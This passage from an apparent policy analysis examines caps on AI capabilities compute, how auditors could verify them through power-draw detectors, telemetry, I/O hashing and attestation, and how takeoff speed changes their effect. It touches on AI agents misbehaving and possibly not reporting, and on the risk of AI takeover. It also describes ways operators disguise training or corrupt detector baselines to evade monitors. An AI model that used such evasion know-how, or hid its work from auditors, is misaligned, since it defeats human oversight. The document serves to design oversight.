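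There is also no visible slowdown. On Epoch's index, the frontier rises by about 14 points a year, so even a complete four-week halt would hold it back by only about one point. Successive models usually differ by more than that. Astra began to reach customers less than a week after OpenAI restarted its largest run, so its results are not evidence of how the delay affected that run. Safety concerns, not weak performance, led OpenAI to withhold the model that might have provided that evidence.

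Failed training runs, forced pauses and the cancelled release delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, and OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of misbehaviour by its agents. Parrack instead suggests that a company that moved more steadily might avoid such setbacks and lose little speed overall. This is plausible for a mild slowdown but much less so for a 15% cap, because a company would need to avoid a great many accidents to make up for a delay of seven to nine months.

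The pauses show that a frontier company can stop valuable work at short notice and restart it, but not that it would stay stopped while its rivals continued. Rodriguez notes that OpenAI's 2025 safety framework lets the company relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

### OpenAI's promise of a fifth

On 5 July 2023, OpenAI announced a new team to work out how to control AI much smarter than people. In *Introducing Superalignment*, Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, who would lead the team, wrote that OpenAI was dedicating "20% of the compute we’ve secured to date over the next four years" to the problem.

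The pledge covered a fifth of the compute OpenAI had "secured to date" in July 2023, so it did not grow as the company bought more chips. That made it a good deal smaller than the promise people often remember, which is 20% of all OpenAI's compute. Even a fifth of what OpenAI spent on compute in 2024 would be less than 3% of the spending it has committed to for 2026. The wording also left open whether the team would get the same amount every year or most of it at the end, and whether "secured" included chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received.

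The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike both resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and had found it increasingly hard to get its research done. A few days later, Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, that the team had never received anything close to the promised amount of compute and that OpenAI had repeatedly refused its requests for more chips.

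Most of these people spoke anonymously, and those who had worked on the team had reason to be disappointed. Their account fits Leike's public statement. But OpenAI didn't publish how much compute it had secured by July 2023 or how much the team received, so nobody outside the company could calculate how far it fell short. The four years don't end until July 2027, so OpenAI could in principle still deliver the compute to other safety researchers, though it would have to decide for itself which research counted.

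The pledge was therefore almost impossible to enforce. No outside auditor had access to the job logs, and the people who knew most about the shortfall were employees asking their own managers for chips. If refused, they could complain internally or leave, but they had no contract to take to court and no regulator to turn to.

So little compute seems to have moved that the episode can't show whether moving more would have slowed OpenAI's capabilities research or made its models safer. It is still relevant to how a rule should be written. Under Larsen and Dean's plan, a company that gave safety research 2% of its current compute instead of 11% would have to publish the lower figure or falsify its records.

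## Technical tests of whether compute use can be verified

A compute cap would fail if a company could publish false figures without being caught. Anthropic has remarked that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, but some aspects of compute use are easier to verify than others. An auditor would want to know, in order of increasing difficulty inside a single company, how many chips the company has, whether they are running, whether they are training a model or serving one, and whether the research on them advances capabilities or safety. Most of the engineering tests so far try to distinguish training from serving, which doesn't quite match the distinction that a cap on capabilities research would make.

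### One experiment, from log to audit

In a hypothetical experiment, a company uses reinforcement learning to make a model better at following long lists of instructions. The model earns points for obeying every instruction, including safety rules, and for finishing the task, so it becomes both more obedient and more skilled. The experiment uses 1,000 chips for three days, or 72,000 chip-hours.

Larsen and Dean's disclosure scheme requires the company to log whether any inference feeds into training, along with details such as the user, the model and the data. The inference entry matters because the model's attempts at the tasks are inference and may run on different chips from the training. If nothing in the log connected the two, the attempts could pass as routine testing.

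The company then converts the total into a common unit. If each of its chips counts as 2.5 H100s, the experiment used 180,000 H100-hours. The ratio is partly a choice, since a newer chip may be twice as fast as an H100 at one kind of calculation and four times as fast at another. Companies should have to fix their ratios in advance so that they can't lower their reported research share by picking favorable ones.

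Classification is the hard step. Under Larsen and Dean's definition, the whole experiment is capabilities work, even if the people who ran it sincerely consider it safety research. Larsen and Dean admit that they can't give a precise definition and that there are many edge cases. They think the exact wording matters little as long as a company can't get large capability gains from compute it has assigned to another category.

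The company also estimates how much of its compute sat idle. Some of the experiment's chips will have sat idle while slow attempts finished. An auditor should count that time as part of the experiment's compute use, because nobody else could use those chips.

Finally, the company publishes its totals and the auditor checks them. If the company classed the experiment correctly, it is counted only in the capabilities total. If the company called it safety research, it enters a pool from which the company must describe about 30 projects drawn at random. An experiment that used 2% of the pool's compute has about a 45% chance of appearing in any one disclosure. If the company ran a similar experiment every two weeks, there is about a 97% chance that at least one would appear within twelve weeks. The auditor would still have to recognise from the description that the experiment was misclassified.

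This kind of sampling catches mislabelled jobs but not jobs the company never logged. To detect those, the auditor needs a figure for total compute that doesn't come from the log.

### Counting chips and spotting idle ones

The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount and allocation of compute among the things people can verify now or in the near future. It notes that compute is measurable and that only a few companies have a great deal of it. Measurements from outside the companies are still rough, and Epoch AI can only give ranges for the chips that five leading developers use. An auditor inside a company could measure compute far more accurately by checking purchase records, leases and electricity bills, and by counting the racks in its buildings.

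Suppose the auditor counts 100,000 chips, which provide 33.6 million chip-hours over two weeks. If the log accounts for 93% of these and the company says the other 7% were idle, about 2.35 million chip-hours have no recorded job. The unlogged experiment would take only 3% of this reported idle time, so idle time is an obvious place to hide it.

An idle chip's supply current looks very different from a busy one's. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a current sensor to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip and built a detector that flags any activity unlike the work it has on record. When the record contained only text generation, the alarm was on for 99.97% of the time the chip sat idle. Kimpson presents this as a failure of the detector, because idling was permitted, but it also shows that a chip serving a model would be hard to pass off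 as idle.

Verification is possible for chips that a company admits to having. An auditor with access to the site can count them and use fairly ordinary equipment to check whether they are running.

Undeclared chips are a bigger problem. A company could rent capacity through another firm, and plenty is available because the largest developers together use less than half of the world's AI compute. Auditors could detect large rentals from payments, contracts and network traffic, but they would need access to the company's accounts as well as its data centres. They might still miss chips that a friendly firm paid for itself.

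### Training or serving?

A model serving customers only runs forwards, from a question to an answer. In training, the chip also works backwards through the model to calculate corrections, then updates the model's internal numbers. The update mostly moves data in and out of memory, so the chip's power draw briefly dips. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, found that this dip was the clearest sign of training. They put a current sensor around the supply cable of an H200 chip and recorded 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work, five seconds at a time. They then disguised the training in four ways and recorded it again.

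Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tried to detect training using only readings that Nvidia chips already produce. They recorded nine of these, including power, temperature and memory use, once a second across 1,404 runs. Over five rounds, they devised new ways to disguise training and retrained their detector on them. By the last round, the evader could study the detector's inner workings.

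Both of those detectors learned from examples of training, whereas Kimpson's learned only from permitted work, so Kimpson did not need to anticipate how a cheat might disguise training. In a further test, Kimpson inserted 188 bursts of training between stretches of ordinary serving. The detector found all of them, typically within three seconds.

A regulator may not be able to put a sensor on every chip, so Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, ask what a single meter on a whole facility could detect. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate and then exchange results in unison, about once a second, so the facility's power use rises and falls in rhythm. Their detector follows that rhythm even as it drifts, but has so far worked only on simulated data.

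| Test | What it measures | Scale | Main result | Against the hardest disguise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Chip's own readings | Nine chip types, up to eight chips together | 98.2% accuracy, 3.06% false positives | 43–87% detection |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current to the chip | One H200, models of 4 to 21 billion parameters | 97% accuracy | 48–88%, or at least 98% with an added rule |
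| Kimpson | Current to the chip | One H200, a model of 168 million parameters | One false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work | At least 99.9% of time windows |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Power of a whole facility | Simulation | At least 96% detection at 1% false alarms | 27% of five-minute windows, 87% of runs within a day |

*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) cited classifiers that reached 95% accuracy but doubted that the results would hold in frontier companies' data centres. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) listed resistance to deliberate disguise as unsolved. The newer tests make substantial progress on this problem, at least for the disguises that researchers have thought of. However, Kimpson did not test disguises tuned against the detector, and Rahman and Tajdari's results show how much such tuning can help an operator.

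Disguising training also makes it less efficient. Gargiulo and Kulp's four methods of disguise slowed training by 28 to 69%. Kimpson and colleagues found that the irregular schedules that best evaded the facility meter needed 93 to 267% more compute to reach the same result, though they measured this on a very small model. With that overhead, a company that secretly used a tenth of its compute for training would gain only as much as it could from openly using 3 to 5%.

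Doubts about scale remain. One false alarm in 8.8 hours is excellent for one chip, but at the same rate a data centre with 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 an hour. Because a frontier training run occupies thousands of chips at once, a verifier could investigate only when many chips raised the alarm together. Larger runs also seem harder to disguise. Rahman and Tajdari caught at least 99.6% of disguised training that used several chips, partly because the chips have to exchange data. But a software update might change how every serving chip behaves at once, and tests on a single H200 cannot show how often that would set off thousands of false alarms.

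The facility meter has a similar weakness. It detects a regular rhythm, which some legitimate work may also produce, such as testing a model on a large batch of questions. Batteries between the chips and the meter could smooth out the rhythm, at a cost. An alarm from this meter is poor evidence of a violation, though it is a good reason to send an inspector.

A dishonest operator could also corrupt the detector's baseline, which in Kimpson's method is a recording of permitted work on the operator's own chips. If the operator secretly trains a model during the recording, the detector may later miss training and raise no alarm. Testing the detector on known training exposes some of these failures, but Kimpson found one that it doesn't expose. The verifier therefore has to supervise the recording closely, so the sensor loses some of the appeal of working without the operator's cooperation.

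It is still too strong to call training on declared chips "unverifiable". Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* gives "This compute is only being used for inference and not training" as an example of a claim that companies could prove. Amodo has an interest in the answer because it hosts the H200 used in both single-chip studies, but the studies support its position for a small number of chips.

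### Whose inference?

A data centre that only runs inference can still support a great deal of capabilities research, including running agents and generating training data. In the imaginary experiment, the company could have the model attempt the tasks in an "inference-only" building and send the results to a small training cluster elsewhere. A power meter can't show whether a chip is serving a customer or running an agent that is designing the next model.

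This limits the value of restricting clusters to inference. The AI Futures Project's long-term plan includes retrofitting clusters in this way. Other proposals would cap the bandwidth between servers, because training a large model across many servers requires them to exchange far more data than serving it does. These designs would help enforce a ban on large training runs, but enforcing a cap that also covers agents requires someone to inspect what data the chips send and who receives it.

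*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes a way to verify how a data centre uses its compute. A device would sit on every cable between the data centre and the outside world. For each piece of data that passes, it would compute a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data. The auditor would keep only the hashes, and the company would keep the data. Later the auditor would pick hashes at random, and the company would have to produce the matching data and re-run the work in a secure facility.

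If a fraction *p* of the records is false, the chance that *k* random checks find at least one false record is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

An auditor who makes 3,200 checks has a 96% chance of catching a company that misreports one record in a thousand, however much traffic there is. By the same arithmetic, an auditor who sampled 30 projects would have only about a 3% chance of catching an error that rare.

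The device is still only a design, but Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration version in a few months. It is meant to stop the results of hidden work from leaving the data centre, not to prevent the work itself. That should work well for a trained model, which is an enormous file. It may work less well for experiments, because the useful result can be a single sentence, such as which of two settings gave the better model. Cankaya and colleagues try to close the small gaps in network traffic through which someone could smuggle a message, but they leave open how to deal with messages hidden in ordinary requests to a model.

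An auditor who re-runs an honest company's work may not get exactly the same results, because, as *Hawkeye* (Badash, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) explains, the same calculation can give slightly different numbers on different hardware. If the auditor tolerates small differences, a dishonest company can hide things within that tolerance. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) describes a way to avoid this tolerance. With enough information about the original run, and provided that the software avoids certain operations, an emulator reproduced language-model inference to the last bit across several types of Nvidia chip. The company did not have to slow its models down. For fine-tuning, *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) instead proposes re-running selected blocks and accepting small numerical differences.

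That re-run would take place in a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor that its operator can't read or alter. The processor can also sign a statement of which software it ran, known as an attestation. Rahman and Tajdari's detector depends on such protections because a company that controls its own chips could report false readings. The detector would need chips that protect the readings from tampering, a signed channel to the regulator, and proof that nobody had replaced the monitoring software. The AI Futures Project thinks a company would find it hard to defeat attestation without physically tampering with its own chips, and considers such tampering unlikely. A government might well tamper with chips in this way. Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of chip security, which concludes that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary.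 They designed their device so that the two sides don't have to trust the same processor.

Once an auditor has an authentic record of the traffic, AI models could do much of the reading. The AI Futures Project points out that an auditor can wipe a model's memory afterwards, which protects customers and trade secrets better than using a human reader would. A request for a recipe should usually be easy to tell apart from an agent's instructions for a training run.

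It is harder to see how the answers are used later. A company can serve a customer in March and train on the conversation, or a paraphrase of it, in June. Under Larsen and Dean's rules, serving the customer then counts as capabilities work. An auditor could compare each training job's data with stored customer traffic and would probably find direct copies. Thorough paraphrases would be hard to trace, and the auditor might have to rely on the code that produced them or the staff who wrote that code.

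A similar difficulty arises when a company stockpiles training data before a cap begins. Casper and colleagues address a related problem, where a developer publishes a half-finished model so that the work on it no longer counts. They suggest that a regulator could count anything the developer had released within, say, the previous six months. A cap could treat data the same way, with an inventory on the first day and recent data counted against the cap when the company trains on it.

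Within the United States, an auditor who can read logs and traffic should be able to distinguish most customer inference from most research inference, but will not be able to do so with sensors alone.

### Safety or capabilities?

No instrument can show how to classify the imaginary experiment, because it would draw the same power and produce the same network traffic whether the researchers wanted an obedient model or a more marketable one. Larsen and Dean's rule doesn't depend on motive, but an auditor still has to judge whether an experiment improves capabilities, and almost any research on how models work might do so eventually.

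Casper and colleagues warn of "safetywashing", in which a company presents ordinary product work as safety work. They would exempt an activity only if it reduces risks to society without making the model more capable, and the developer would have to justify each exemption in an itemised report that others can audit. Filtering child abuse material out of training data would qualify, but the instruction-following experiment would not, because the model became more capable.

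One way to discourage such disguises is to require companies to publish the research, as the AI Futures Project proposed in August. The proposal also described an alternative that keeps the work private. Auditors would confirm that the company was using the compute for safety research, estimate how much the company would gain by building the findings into its best models, and adjust the safety requirement accordingly. For the imaginary experiment, they could test the model on tasks unrelated to safety, before and after training, and then check whether the company used the same method in its next product. Auditors could then measure part of what they would otherwise have to judge, but only months after the company had used the compute.

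Nobody knows how well auditors would make this distinction. The check that Anthropic dropped from METR's assessment would have been a useful trial. A company could run an inexpensive first test by giving the same hundred job records to two teams of auditors and measuring how often they agree. If they disagreed on a third of the jobs, a cap that depended on the distinction would be hard to enforce.

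Mistaking capabilities research for safety research does limited damage. In Larsen and Dean's example, capabilities research gets 20% of compute after the redirection, and safety and other non-capabilities research gets 11%. If all of that 11% were disguised capabilities work, the true capabilities share would be 31%. With a compute elasticity of 0.5, research would go about a quarter faster than the auditors believed. Serving customers takes 51%, so a company that secretly used all of it for capabilities research could more than triple its capabilities compute. Auditors should therefore spend more time looking for false customers than for false safety research.

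The exact split of compute between safety and capabilities work is close to unverifiable. A cap on capabilities compute can still work if it counts mixed work as capabilities work and keeps the share exempted for safety work fairly small.

### American auditors and foreign inspectors

Verifying compute use is much easier when the auditors work inside the company. The AI Futures Project proposes giving them the access of a privileged employee, so they could read the code, follow a job from the log to the results and ask the people involved what it was for. They could be employed by an independent organisation, a government agency or even a rival company. A company that lied to them would risk prosecution, and a court could order it to hand over records.

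Employees are probably the best protection against a large fraud. The AI Futures Project thinks interviewing whistleblowers and protecting them legally might be enough to verify how a company divides its compute, if the penalties for cheating were harsh. Hiding a fifth of a frontier company's chips would require many people to keep quiet, including data centre staff, researchers and whoever pays the bills. When OpenAI failed to deliver the compute it had promised its safety team, the people who knew had no regulator to tell.

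This protection weakens as AI takes over the research. A project that needs fifty researchers today might later need three people and several thousand agents, and the agents may not report anything. Larsen and Dean's logs would include transcripts of some internal AI work, which would partly make up for having fewer human witnesses, but auditors would need to be sure the transcripts were complete.

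Two governments that distrust each other can't rely on any of this. Neither has a court that can compel the other, and a government that wanted to cheat could silence employees and help a company falsify its records. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) notes that states may be able to reach an agreement only if they can check each other's compliance. The AI Futures Project expects that, without advance preparation, each government might temporarily have to shut down most of its AI chips, since an idle data centre is far easier to check than one running a mixture of permitted and forbidden work.

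Outside sensors are more valuable in this setting. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) ranks classifying workloads by their power draw or bandwidth among the most effective options if states need verification soon, because the technology exists and inspectors would need only limited access. An inspector could record a chip's power signature while reviewing the code it runs, then monitor only the power. Kimpson later tested essentially this method on one chip.

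The Machine Intelligence Research Institute wants to halt progress towards superintelligence for as long as the danger lasts, and has drafted a treaty with much blunter rules than a percentage cap. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, would ban any training run above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. Training DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 16 of them would pass the lower threshold in about 18 days but would need about five years to reach the ban.

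At first, inspectors would have continuing physical access to the chips at monitored sites. Later, tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips could replace some inspections. Scher and colleagues accept that inspections would risk leaking sensitive information. An American company might tolerate auditors from METR reading its code but would be far less willing to let Chinese inspectors into the building.

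Under the treaty, no one has to determine what share of research is for safety, which removes one source of dispute. But better algorithms would keep making models below the threshold more capable, so the treaty also prohibits research that advances towards superintelligence. Scher and colleagues want to keep these prohibitions narrow and to enforce them through national law and several kinds of verification. Someone would still have to decide whether particular experiments were dangerous, and some of those experiments would fit on 16 chips.

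Counting chips may also go from the easiest task to one of the hardest when it is done between states. The draft treaty would combine supply-chain records, compulsory reporting, intelligence work, monitoring of electricity use and inspections at short notice. Advanced chips are made in only a few places, so new ones should be fairly easy to track. Existing chips are harder to track. Smuggled chips recently made up about a fifth of China's AI compute, so American authorities had already lost track of a great many while trying to control their export. Fingerprints and power meters don't help with undeclared data centres, so the AI Futures Project wants governments to start preventing the build-up of such "dark compute" now, before any agreement exists.

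## Expert judgement: what moving compute does under fast and gradual takeoff

An auditor may be able to confirm that a company keeps to a cap, but the cap's effect depends on how takeoff would have gone without it. Nobody has seen a takeoff, so anyone planning for one has to rely on conflicting forecasts.

### What the forecasters were asked

In November 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project debated the AI researcher Ege Erdil. They disagreed mainly about how likely it is that, before 2029, an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert. Kokotajlo put the probability above 50% and Erdil put it at around 20% (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). They agreed that the difference was not huge and that either probability is high enough to need a serious plan.

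On other questions they sound much further apart. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, while Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. But full automation presumably includes physical work, and Erdil expects robots in 2027 to fold laundry at roughly human speed. A person could consistently expect AI to take over AI research by 2030 and plumbers to still have work in 2040.

The AI Futures Project's medians of 2027 to 2030 are for the Automated Coder, a much earlier milestone than either of these. A company could prefer its AI to all its software engineers while people still chose every experiment.

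The most useful forecast for pacing is how long takeoff would last once it began, but most headline numbers don't include it. Erdil's 20% combines a date with a type of takeoff, so a person could give that number because they expect takeoff either to come late or to be slow. The AI Futures Model forecasts the duration, but its range runs from months to more than a decade.

These forecasters are also not representative of AI researchers. People who write at length about takeoff usually think it matters, and they talk to each other. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosted the debate, would have said earlier in 2026 that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now expects it by 2030 (Patel 2026, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*). He thanks Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the 15% cap, for help researching and writing the essay, so his change of mind isn't independent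 support for the AI Futures Project's view.

Paul Christiano, whose 2018 prediction is a standard statement of gradual takeoff, now expects AI to improve much faster within a year or two as it automates AI research. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, also puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 50% if companies build AI as fast and as easily as they can. He may not have changed his mind about the shape of takeoff, since his gradual version always ended in very fast growth.

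Other forecasts extend the trend in the length of tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take a human. Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) reports that the task length at which the best models succeed about half the time rose from 30 seconds in 2022 to about 12 hours in 2026. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought 100 hours by the end of 2026 was not unreasonable, which would take about three more doublings. But these are well-specified tasks, and the people who expect a gradual takeoff mostly doubt that AI will do as well on the rest of research.

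### Lossy self-improvement

Nathan Lambert accepts that models are becoming central to AI development, but he argues in *Lossy self-improvement*, from his newsletter Interconnects, that friction will keep progress closer to linear than exponential.

Some of the friction comes from the work itself. An agent can lower a model's error on a test, but researchers have long known that this doesn't always make the model more useful. The best researchers make many ideas work together in one model. Lambert says that over 90% of the difficulty in the later stages of training lies in the last 1 to 3% of performance, especially if the model mustn't get worse at something else. During his doctorate, enthusiasts expected software to design neural networks automatically, but such software never changed his job.

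Adding more agents also helps less and less. A researcher gains a lot from three or four, but few people could think of 300 useful tasks a day. Lambert illustrates this with Amdahl's law, a formula from computer design. If *n* agents can divide a fraction *p* of the work between them, and the rest goes at the old speed, the whole job speeds up by

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*n*)

With unlimited agents, the speedup approaches 1/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of the work agents can do. The speedup is twofold if they can do half of the work and twentyfold if they can do 95%. Amdahl's law is a good reason to expect a limit, but a twentyfold speedup would still mean a very fast takeoff. Lambert's argument depends on the human share of the work staying large, and his evidence for that is mostly his own experience of training models.

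Lambert's last source of friction is that executives, not agents, will decide who gets billions of dollars of compute, though he says this isn't substantial.

The best score on Epoch's index has risen in a straight line since late 2024, which fits Lambert's forecast. METR's finding that Anthropic has roughly doubled its pace fits the forecast less well, unless Anthropic was mainly catching up.

### Data and diffusion

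Tom Reed, a former researcher at the think tank GovAI, expects a shortage of data to slow the loop. He told Transformer that AI research consists of many skills people learn from experience, such as coordinating dozens of projects or running a huge cluster, and that much of the necessary data doesn't exist. Even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and narrated their work, companies would need months of recordings, and the first attempt to train on them would probably fail. Reed thinks such delays would add several years to takeoff.

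Tom Davidson replies that people learn from far less data than AI does. A teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, so a better learning algorithm must be possible, and AI companies have plenty of money to look for one. But human learning doesn't indicate how soon anyone will find it.

In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) describes how he and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, compared public training datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026. They found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better designs did. Most of the improvement in data came from filtering text and generating new text, which AI researchers can do without expertise in other fields. If so, AI that automates AI research will also automate much of the work on data.

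This reply is good for pretraining but weaker for reinforcement learning. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds training environments for frontier developers, says human expertise is the bottleneck there. For example, an environment that trains models to resist hidden malicious instructions requires skilled attackers, and there are few to hire. McIntyre warns that companies will "just produce slop" if they go too fast.

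If Reed and McIntyre are right, a compute cap would also have less effect. It would slow data generation, which takes chips, but it would not slow a company that was waiting for experts to record their work.

People also expect a gradual takeoff because new technology spreads slowly. Technologik's *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* gives the example of an AI asked to cure Alzheimer's disease. Other AI systems might build it a data centre and a power station with hardly any human involvement, but the cure would still have to work in human bodies and satisfy regulators. This is a strong argument against sudden change in the whole economy, but a weak one against a fast takeoff inside an AI company, where a new model can start work without waiting for anyone's approval. Slow adoption would affect self-improvement mainly through revenue, since a company whose revenue disappoints can't keep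 buying chips.

### Patel's comparison with mathematics

Patel's case for a fast takeoff starts with how suddenly AI became good at mathematics. In 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2024 they could barely solve problems from a high-school competition. In 2025 they reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Patel says that in autumn 2026 a model took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics.

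The philosopher Toby Ord objects that AI is automating proof, with very little sign that it can ask powerful questions or open up new fields. Patel answers that this matters less to AI companies than to mathematicians, who want to understand why something is true. A company is happy with any change that makes training more efficient, even if nobody understands it. He adds that researchers already knew most of the ideas behind the transformer before 2017. He relays an Anthropic researcher's argument that someone could have combined them two years earlier, and that AI is particularly good at patiently combining known ideas.

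Critics reply that AI research has no equivalent of a correct proof, because someone must first decide what to measure. Patel suggests measuring how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. Lambert would object that a model can get better at predicting text without becoming more useful. The video game is a better measure because it tests the ability to learn something new, which today's models lack.

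A bigger weakness in the comparison is that checking a formal proof takes little compute, while finding out whether a new training method works requires a training run, perhaps a large one. AI could therefore become as good at proposing experiments as it is at proposing proofs and still have to wait for chips to run them. This makes Patel's fastest scenarios less likely, but it makes a compute cap more useful if he is right about the rest.

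### One cap, three takeoffs

The table applies Gan's equation to a company that cuts its capabilities research from 64% to 15% of its compute on the first day of takeoff. Total compute doubles every six months in the first two cases and every year in the gradual one. As before, research becomes ten times as productive by the end.

| Takeoff | Compute elasticity | Length at full speed | Length under the cap | Extra time in the upper half of the capability scale |
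|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, driven by software | 0.5 | 6 months | 10.7 months | 23 days |
| Limited by compute | 0.8 | 18 months | 29 months | 12 days |
| Gradual | 0.5 | 60 months | 82 months | 26 days |

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that in a fast takeoff driven by software, the company soon has far more AI agents doing research than there are leading human researchers. The cap delays the takeoff's end by less than five months. If the agents are so good at saving compute that the elasticity falls to 0.3, the delay is under three months. If the cap covers the agents' own chips and the elasticity rises to 0.8, the delay is about seven months. A careful definition of capabilities research makes the most difference in this kind of takeoff. The delay does society little harm, because people wait a few months longer for new cures and inventions while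 customers get nearly three times as much use of existing models.

A cap is most effective per chip moved when compute limits takeoff. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* calls this limit the best objection to a software-driven explosion, but argues that it probably wouldn't matter until the late stages. Whitfill and colleagues found that the length of task a model can do rose with its training compute in much the same way in two families of open models, Llama and Qwen. Using OpenAI's forecasts of its compute, they calculate that AI able to do month-long tasks with 80% reliability could arrive seven years later than the recent trend suggests. If they are right, progress may slow considerably without a cap, and there is less reason to impose one.

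Gradual takeoff brings the longest delay and the most harm from it. Every advance arrives up to 22 months late, including the medical discoveries and robots that Fist and Khan's *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* lists among the benefits a slowdown would postpone. The delay would do less harm if companies and governments had still not made full use of the models they already had. Rodriguez and Cox relay the view that even AI frozen at today's level would change society as much as the internet did, over about 20 years. Moving chips to customers would speed up that change.

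Noahpinion argues that pacing is more useful under steady progress than in an explosion, because safety researchers could catch up. That is plausible, but in a five-year takeoff they would already have years to work. The benefits of a 15% cap seem too small to justify its drawbacks in that case, which is a good argument for the Institute for Progress's plan to move compute only after a company crosses a danger threshold.

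### Most of the delay comes early

In all three cases, the cap adds less than a month to the upper half of the capability scale, where most of the danger is. The AI Futures Project concedes that the timing of the delay under a constant compute share is "the opposite of what we want", because extra time is more valuable late in takeoff.

The nine-month rule again lengthens the dangerous stretch much more than the cap does, because an old model falls further behind as progress speeds up. In the six-month takeoff, the rule extends the total to about 13 months and the upper half from five and a half weeks to almost four months. The cap extends the upper half to only about two months.

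Time at low capability has some value. The AI Futures Project points out that staying at lower levels for longer leaves less for rivals to take while companies can't protect their models from theft or distillation. Companies can also improve their security, and governments can train auditors, without access to a dangerous model. Researchers who need to study deception by much more capable models gain far less from this time.

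A regulator could combine the two rules. Larsen and Dean's website discusses using the same compute disclosures to verify that companies wait before using new models for research, so combining the rules would require few extra auditors. But the wait would have to be much longer than Anthropic's 14 days.

### When to start

Suppose takeoff would last six months and the company adopts the cap a year before takeoff would otherwise begin. Takeoff then starts 7.4 months late and lasts 1.7 months longer, for a total delay of about nine months. A cap that begins on the first day of takeoff causes only half as much delay, but all of it comes during takeoff.

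Waiting for a takeoff to begin before imposing the cap is risky, though. If the government takes three months to agree that a six-month takeoff has begun, the cap delays the end of the takeoff by 2.7 months instead of 4.7. Passing a new law could easily take more than three months.

Christiano thinks companies should probably slow down now, until they have the security, governance and risk management to stop later when it matters most. The AI Futures Project argues that early pacing sets a precedent and teaches institutions how to do it. Both arguments support practising soon, but practice doesn't require a cap as low as 15%. The group's suggested trial, a safety minimum of 5 to 20% of compute, would give auditors real disputes to settle and be much less burdensome.

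There is also a case for waiting. Technologik argues that using more intelligence to speed up safety research is at least as sensible as slowing down so that people can do it themselves. A company that slows down too early uses up its lead before its AI can do much of this work. The best schedule is probably a loose cap now that tightens when takeoff begins, with a model-age rule for the later stages. Kokotajlo's forecast would justify tightening the cap almost at once, while someone who accepts Erdil's could reasonably wait for more evidence.

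### When the cap comes off

A company that raises the share of its compute used for research from 15% back to 64% multiplies its research compute by 4.3. With an elasticity of 0.5, its research immediately becomes about twice as fast. This is compute overhang, and it raises the worry that pacing could turn a gradual takeoff into an abrupt one.

A one-year cap has a modest effect. If a company begins a takeoff that would otherwise take 18 months under the cap, then drops the cap after 12 months, it finishes in just under 21 months, a delay of about three months. It also gets through the upper half of the capability scale two weeks faster than if it had never slowed down, because it has more chips than it would have had at the same level of capability without the cap.

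A long pause could be much worse. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* examines the AI Futures Project's plan for the US and China to stop improving software from about 2030 while continuing to build chips. Under the plan, total compute would rise about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. If the deal collapsed in 2033, an explosion that would have taken a year would take about two weeks. If the deal collapsed in 2040, the explosion might take a day. These figures imply an elasticity of about 0.7. At that elasticity, lifting the 15% cap would make research 2.8 times as fast, rather than twice as fast.

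Methods may accumulate too. According to AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, a lab that stops large training runs and later resumes them would end up somewhere between catching up with its old path and merely continuing at its old rate. Anthropic may provide a small test, since it has put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January 2027, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. If its researchers keep improving their methods in the meantime, it will lose less than six weeks of progress. A reader commented under *Cruxes for overhang* that a shortage of compute might also push researchers towards efficient methods they had neglected, some of which would work on larger clusters too. If such methods halved the compute that experiments need, ending the cap would be like having 8.5 times the compute, and research would go almost three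 times as fast.

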